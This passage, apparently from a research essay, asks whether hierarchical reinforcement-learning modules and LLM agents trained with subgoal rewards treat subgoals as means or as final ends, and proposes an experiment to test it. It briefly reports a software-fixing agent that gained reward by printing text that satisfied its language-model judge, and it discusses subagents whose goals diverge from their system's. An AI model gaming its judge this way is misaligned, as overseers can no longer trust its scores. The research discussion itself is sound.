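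Without separate values, designers protect the task mainly by limiting the size of the extra rewards, as with the small, safe pickup bonus in the taxi example. In HIPIF, a step can lose at most 0.4 points, while completing the task earns 10. In the software study, completing a stage in a failed attempt scores −0.8, while failing a stage in a successful attempt scores 0.5, so the stage rewards alone can never make failure better than success.

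A single model has one advantage over h-DQN's controller, which received only a goal and an image of the game. HIPIF's model receives both the task description and the current subgoal, and it assesses the subgoal after every action, so it could respond at once to news that the subgoal had become pointless. However, its instructions only let it judge a subgoal complete or incomplete, and neither fits a cancelled subgoal very well.

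### What happens when the reward stops?

The closest evidence comes from the trailer-editing agent whose step reward fell to zero. The behaviour that the step reward had encouraged did not disappear after 20 more updates with the outcome reward alone. The agent looked at an average of 130 images per attempt, compared with 144 for the agent with a fixed step reward and 84 for the agent with none. It corrected itself in 36 per cent of its steps, more often than either of those agents. However, it made far fewer tool calls than the agent with the fixed reward and finished far more of its attempts.

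This might mean the agent had come to pursue inspection for its own sake. But it also had the best task scores, so inspecting the images may simply have helped, and the outcome reward would then have sustained the habit. Inspection is also a way of working, not a subgoal the agent can reach.

Zheng and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of their milestone rewards during training. Keeping the weight constant instead did not lower the success rate, and slightly raised it on one set of tasks. This is evidence that the milestones stayed useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent would pursue a milestone that had become useless.

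*MIRA*, whose agent is not a language model, gives a theoretical reason to expect the influence of bad subgoals to fade. The guidance its agent gets from a language model shrinks to zero during training, and learning from the task reward should then correct any errors the guidance introduced. This argument requires the agent to keep trying alternatives. In GRPO, if every attempt in a group reaches the same useless subgoal, comparing their scores can't show whether skipping it would be better.

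None of these studies took away the reward for a subgoal and then tested the agent where that subgoal no longer served the task. A household task from HIPIF would suit such an experiment. The agent has to put a cool tomato in the microwave, and one of its subgoals is to cool the tomato in the fridge. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train two copies of a model on tasks like this, one with a bonus for cooling the food and one with the outcome reward alone, until they succeed equally often.
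2. Stop training and give both copies tasks in which the tomato is already cold and the text states this clearly. Set the limit on actions so low that a trip to the fridge makes the agent fail.
3. Lock the fridge in some of the tasks and provide another way to cool food.
4. Resume training with the outcome reward alone, and count the updates until the trips stop.

The copy trained without the bonus is needed for comparison because it will also have learned to visit the fridge. If both copies immediately skip the fridge, they were cooling food as a means to the task. If both still go, the cause is probably a habit that any successful training would produce. If only the copy with the bonus goes, and it looks for another way to cool the tomato when the fridge is locked, the bonus has produced something much more like a goal.

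The last stage would show how long the pursuit can persist when training works against it. A strong tendency could last a long time, because when every attempt in a group goes to the fridge and fails, their relative scores are all zero. Training then doesn't discourage the trips until an attempt happens to skip the fridge.

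## Arguments for and against counting subtasks as goals

The cold tomato experiment could show what an agent does when a subgoal no longer helps with the task. But people who agree about the results could still disagree about whether the agent, or some part of it, has the subgoal as a goal. The argument against calling it a goal starts with how programs such as MAXQ and h-DQN add up rewards.

### The bookkeeping argument

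The argument has three premises:

1. A subtask runs only when the level above expects more task reward from calling it than from calling anything else.
2. The subtask's pseudo-reward is never part of that expectation.
3. Whatever an agent pursues only for its contribution to a further end is a means.

Fetching the passenger is therefore a means to the reward for delivery, and the pseudo-reward is only a number that helps the program fetch well. This seems right for a fully trained taxi program with accurate values, in which Root calls Get only because of the points expected to follow.

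During training, though, programs call subtasks partly at random to learn what they lead to, so a subtask sometimes runs even when the level above doesn't predict task reward from it. A defender of the argument can reply that this exploration also serves the task in the long run.

Hierarchies with more than two levels are a bigger problem. Get calls Navigate, and Get chooses between its actions by its inner values, which include its own pseudo-reward. Navigate therefore runs partly because it serves Get's subgoal. In a feudal hierarchy, a middle manager gets rewards only from the manager above it, so the task reward plays no direct part in its choice of orders. Dayan and Hinton point out that each manager must still satisfy its own super-manager or face punishment, until the whole system satisfies the goal at the top. Each subtask is then a means to the subgoal above it, in a chain that ends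 at the task. The argument still holds in this form, but only if every subgoal serves the one above it.

The pseudo-reward never enters the expectation in MAXQ, h-DQN or reward-respecting subtasks. It does enter when a program records a missed subgoal as a return of zero, or when a designer adds subgoal bonuses to the whole agent's reward. The bookkeeping argument therefore doesn't apply to most of the language-model agents in the previous section.

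A subtask can also act against the task after the level above has called it. Suppose a taxi's upper level can't interrupt a fetch. Nine times in ten, fetching and delivering a passenger earns 6 points overall. One time in ten, the passenger cancels as the taxi sets off, but the taxi drives to the empty kerb anyway and loses 20 points. On average, a call is worth

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 3.4

If the alternative is worth nothing, the upper level should make the call. (If it could end the fetch at the moment of cancellation without losing any points, a call would be worth 5.4.)

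The upper level's expectation already includes the wasted trips, so it explains why the taxi began the fetch. Only the fetching module's own values explain why the taxi keeps driving after the cancellation, when an accurate estimate of the task reward would favour stopping. A defender can rightly say that calling the module is still the best available policy, even with the wasted trips, but for the rest of a wasted trip, nothing in the running program represents the pickup as a means. The defender's argument is stronger for a program that reconsiders all its subtasks after every step, because each step of the fetch then has to be justified by the expected task reward.

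The premise about means also doesn't specify whose pursuit it refers to. Root calls Get only for what Get contributes, but Get's choices don't depend on that contribution.

### A hierarchy of little Skinners

The opposing argument is that a subgoal can be a module's final end, if a final end is whatever something pursues regardless of what it leads to. Some modules receive a subgoal but no information about the task, learn only from the pseudo-reward for reaching it, and pursue it even when doing so reduces task reward.

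Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers and h-DQN's controller fit this description. The Get subtask fits it less well, because its objective includes the task reward lost on the way to the passenger. A reward-respecting option fits it even less well, because its objective also includes an estimate of future task reward.

Dayan and Hinton's picture of a rat's mind as "a hierarchy of little Skinners" illustrates the argument. An experimenter who rewards a rat for pressing a lever may want data for a paper, but nobody would say that the paper is the rat's goal. Similarly, a manager may order a drive to the station in order to find a passenger, but the sub-manager is not trying to find the passenger.

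However, the rat presses the lever to get food, so pressing the lever is a means. Perhaps reaching the station is likewise only a means to the module's reward. In h-DQN this makes no practical difference, because the critic gives reward only for reaching the goal. On Abel and Ho's account, the reward is just a way to write down a ranking of policies, with those that reach the goal soonest at the top. But if the judge makes mistakes, an agent can get the reward without reaching the subgoal. The software-fixing agent did so by printing text that satisfied the language model judging it, so it is harder to call completing the stage its end.

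It is also unclear which end h-DQN's controller would have. One network handles every goal, and the current goal is part of its input. The controller could have a series of short-lived ends, such as reaching a ladder and then a key, or one lasting end of pursuing whatever goal it is given. Dayan and Hinton's description of sub-managers that "just learn to obey their managers" suggests the second. This question doesn't arise for Get, whose subgoal never changes.

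### Is a module too limited to have ends?

One reply is that a module is too simple to have ends. h-DQN's controller only assigns values to actions, has no information about what lies beyond the subgoal, and can't compare the subgoal with anything else. But the meta-controller is similarly simple, since it only assigns values to goals and can't evaluate the task reward. If this simplicity rules out ends, then scoring points isn't an end for the whole agent either, and the subtask can't be a means to it.

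A more careful version would set a threshold, and an experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) suggests one. A simulated bird searched for worms in three dead-end corridors, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. When the bird could not plan at all, it moved at random whatever its reward was, so there would be no point in calling any reward its goal. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, it could always find a route to the worm, and a reward for worms alone worked best.

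Between these extremes, the bird often could not plan far enough ahead to reach the worm. It then did better with an extra reward for actions it had not recently tried from its current position. In some cases, choosing the right reward helped at least as much as letting the bird plan two steps further ahead.

In a harder version, the bird could detect a worm only when it was on the same square. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on actions the bird had not recently tried as on worms, and the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps. With a reward for worms alone, it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps. Even a bird moving at random ate one about every 170 steps.

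Sorg and colleagues conclude that because agents are often limited, designers should often give them goals different from the designers' own. An agent's limits are therefore a reason for it to have a separate goal, as long as it is capable enough for its reward to affect its behaviour. h-DQN's controller meets that condition because, unlike a module that runs a fixed script, it would go somewhere else if given a different reward.

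Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a separate reward. This supports calling subgoals devices, because an agent with enough foresight could do without them. But the conjecture explains why a designer supplies a subgoal, not how the module pursues it.

### Whose end is it?

The other reply distinguishes a module's goal from the agent's goal. This removes much of the conflict, because the bookkeeping argument is about the whole agent and the opposing argument is about one part. A company may aim at profit while its payroll office aims to pay everyone on time. Similarly, h-DQN as a whole could aim to maximize reward from the environment while its controller aims to reach subgoals.

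But this assumes that the whole agent has the same aim as its top level. While the taxi drives to the empty kerb, everything it does follows the subgoal, and an observer would have no reason to attribute any other goal to it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats such conflicts as a danger. An agent may run other optimizers as subroutines, intentionally or not, and they can cause problems if they are powerful and their goals don't match its own. The agent therefore has to keep them weak, contain them or align them fully with its goals. The taxi's fetching module is weak, because it can only drive and pick people up, and contained, because it stops after the pickup. These limits explain why its separate goal does so little harm, but they don't show that it lacks one.

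### Choosing an end and pursuing it

The bookkeeping argument is an inference from why the upper level chose a subgoal to how the agent pursues it. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that even one person can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. Kate, a teenager, chooses surgery because she wants to settle on a career, but later pursues it for its own sake. By then she has already achieved her goal of settling on a career and no longer has to pursue it. Schmidtz calls that goal a *maieutic* end, after the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends.

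If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, surgery would be merely a means to it, and she would lose her reason to continue if she stopped caring about prestige.

Someone might object that people must pursue an end for the same reason they chose it. Schmidtz replies that this is a claim about human psychology, and an implausible one. A person may cultivate a love of writing to help get a university job, and still want to write after retiring. With h-DQN, we can settle the question by looking at the program, where the meta-controller chooses a ladder based on predicted points but the controller's memory contains no points.

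h-DQN's choice of a ladder isn't maieutic, though. Kate achieves her original aim just by settling on a career, whereas the meta-controller gains nothing by settling on a goal unless points follow. Schmidtz's example of broccoli is closer. Someone might be healthier if they ate broccoli for the taste and not for their health. They then have a reason to make the taste an end in itself, but only as long as they care about health. In the same way, the points are the reason for having a controller that pursues ladders regardless of points. OaK, the proposed agent that would set itself problems to learn from, might come closer to Kate.

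Kate also differs from h-DQN in that she both chooses her career and pursues it. In h-DQN, one module chooses the subgoal and another pursues it, so neither has a final end that it chose for the sake of something else. HIPIF's language model both sets its subgoals and carries them out. It would resemble Kate if it kept pursuing a subgoal for its own sake after the original reason for it no longer applied.

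Schmidtz also describes *constitutive* ends, which are part of a larger end. For someone who wants exercise, a two-mile run is itself exercise, not exactly a means to it. Picking up a passenger is arguably part of serving them in the same way, while passing a landmark in a maze is only a step along a route. A programmer could assign the same pseudo-reward to both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Reaching a ladder may also be constitutive for h-DQN's controller, if the controller's lasting end is to carry out the meta-controller's orders.

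### The reward and the reason for it

In animals, the process that selected the reward lies outside the agent. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish between the reward that an agent learns from and the standard used to select that reward, which they call *fitness*. They simulated agents on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and none for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

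Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness that agents accumulated over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness penalized thirst. The best function overall gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. If the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents didn't eat often enough.

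Drinking increased fitness only as a means to eating, but the agent was rewarded directly for relieving its thirst. Unlike a MAXQ pseudo-reward, this reward counted toward the whole agent's total, so too much of it could make the agent eat less often.

In another experiment, food came in boxes, but in one condition none appeared for the first 10,000 steps, half of each agent's lifetime. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before doing so improved their fitness, so they could use the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with a reward based only on fitness still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. If an artificial agent can have a subgoal as an end, opening boxes before the food appeared is a good candidate, because nothing in the agent's experience had yet linked it to food.

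A human designer can take the place of evolution in choosing an agent's rewards. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) describes an *optimal reward problem*, in which a designer judges an agent's behaviour by one reward function and chooses which reward function to build into the agent. h-DQN's meta-controller makes a similar choice each time it sets a goal, since the goal determines what the critic rewards.

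Psychology offers another way to separate built-in ends from learned means. Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a signal an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal unless food often follows it. The chance to explore keeps its appeal without being paired with food, and the evidence suggests that evolution built in this appeal.

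h-DQN shows both patterns. A ladder is like exploration for the controller, because the critic keeps paying for it whether or not points follow. For the meta-controller, it is like a signal of food.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues nevertheless argue that rewards for activities that are enjoyable in themselves differ only in degree from rewards for specific outcomes. The difference, in their view, is how directly the rewarded behaviour relates to evolutionary success.

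### Do instrumental goals leave room for other goals?

Some people who work on AI alignment see a difference in kind between instrumental and final goals. On their view, pursuing something as a means involves leaving the rest of the plan intact. A driver with a day of jobs ahead will fetch the first passenger without draining the battery or blocking the garage, because later jobs need both. If fetching that passenger were all that mattered, the driver could ignore the battery and the garage once the passenger was aboard. Only instrumental goals, then, would come with limits that protect other subgoals.

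Many subtasks have no access to the other subtasks in their hierarchy. Suppose a taxi can fetch a passenger by a fast route of four moves, which drains the battery, or a slow route of six moves, which doesn't. If the battery is drained, recharging before the delivery loses another 10 points. With no discounting except in h-DQN, where γ is 0.99 and the critic pays 1 point, the subtasks would value the routes as follows:

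| Subtask | Fast route | Slow route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-DQN controller | 0.97 | 0.95 | fast |
| MAXQ, same pseudo-reward (0) for every pickup | −4 | −6 | fast |
| MAXQ, pseudo-reward of −10 for a pickup with a drained battery | −14 | −6 | slow |
| Reward-respecting option with accurate value estimates | −14 + bonus | −6 + bonus | slow |

The slow route is better for the whole job because it loses 6 points before the delivery instead of 14. By this criterion, the controller's subgoal looks like a final goal and the reward-respecting option's subgoal looks like an instrumental one, although the upper level would use both to get the same deliveries. A MAXQ subtask's goal could look like either, depending on its pseudo-reward. The −10 in effect penalizes Get for using charge needed for Put.

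However, setting the right penalty requires an estimate of what the other subtasks need, and MAXQ programmers face the same difficulty when they set exit values. A general rule, such as using few resources and keeping actions reversible, would avoid this. But a loose rule may be easy to get around, and a strict one could stop the agent from doing anything useful. The agent could instead check each action against the final goal, but a feudal sub-manager has no access to that goal.

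### Power and management

Richard Ngo takes the opposite view and considers the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals confused. In his account of human values, early goals lead to strategies, which become fixed and lead to further strategies. We can describe such a system by asking which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

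In h-DQN, the meta-controller has power over the subgoal, but it also depends on the controller. The meta-controller's values reflect how well the controller reaches each goal on the list, so they would become useless if a programmer replaced the list. We might miss this dependence if we only called the subgoals means and didn't ask about power.

Still, wanting something as a means differs from wanting it for itself in a way that power doesn't capture. Someone who eats broccoli only for their health has a reason to stop if they learn that it does them no good, while someone who eats it for the taste needs no belief about its effects. The meta-controller's estimates function like the belief about health, and the controller has nothing like them. Also, not every strategy becomes a value. Many people do a job for the money and never come to love it.

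*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a forum post written in reply to Ngo, draws a different distinction, between managed and unmanaged processes. Suppose a process for getting caffeine starts another process for getting coffee. If the coffee machine breaks and the first process settles for tea, the coffee process should stop, and it should certainly not interfere with other processes to get to a coffee shop. A managed process works within limits set by another process, which can also change or penalize it. An unmanaged process has no such restrictions. Most cases fall between these extremes.

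On this scale, Get is more managed when Root can interrupt it, even though its pseudo-reward is the same either way. h-DQN's controller is managed when it receives a goal, then unmanaged until it finishes. It would keep going for coffee after the tea was ready, but only because the meta-controller has no way to stop it. Resisting the meta-controller to get the coffee would be different, because the controller would need some information about the meta-controller and a way to affect it.

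The post also reports an impression that close management makes processes weaker. But in the fickle taxi example, letting the program interrupt its subtasks improved its final performance, which suggests otherwise, at least for simple programs.

Some comments on the post question whether people contain separate agents. A commenter who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience argues that a person is one agent that switches between loosely ranked goals, and that these goals compete for attention but don't make plans against each other. h-DQN's controller fits this description fairly well, since it is a single network that pursues one goal at a time. Another commenter disagrees and describes drives that conflict at the same time, for example over whether to go to bed.

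Another comment points out that "managed" suggests active control, while many processes serve a larger goal only because something selected them for it. When Root can't interrupt Get, Get's fetching serves deliveries only because the programmer chose a suitable subgoal and pseudo-reward in advance.
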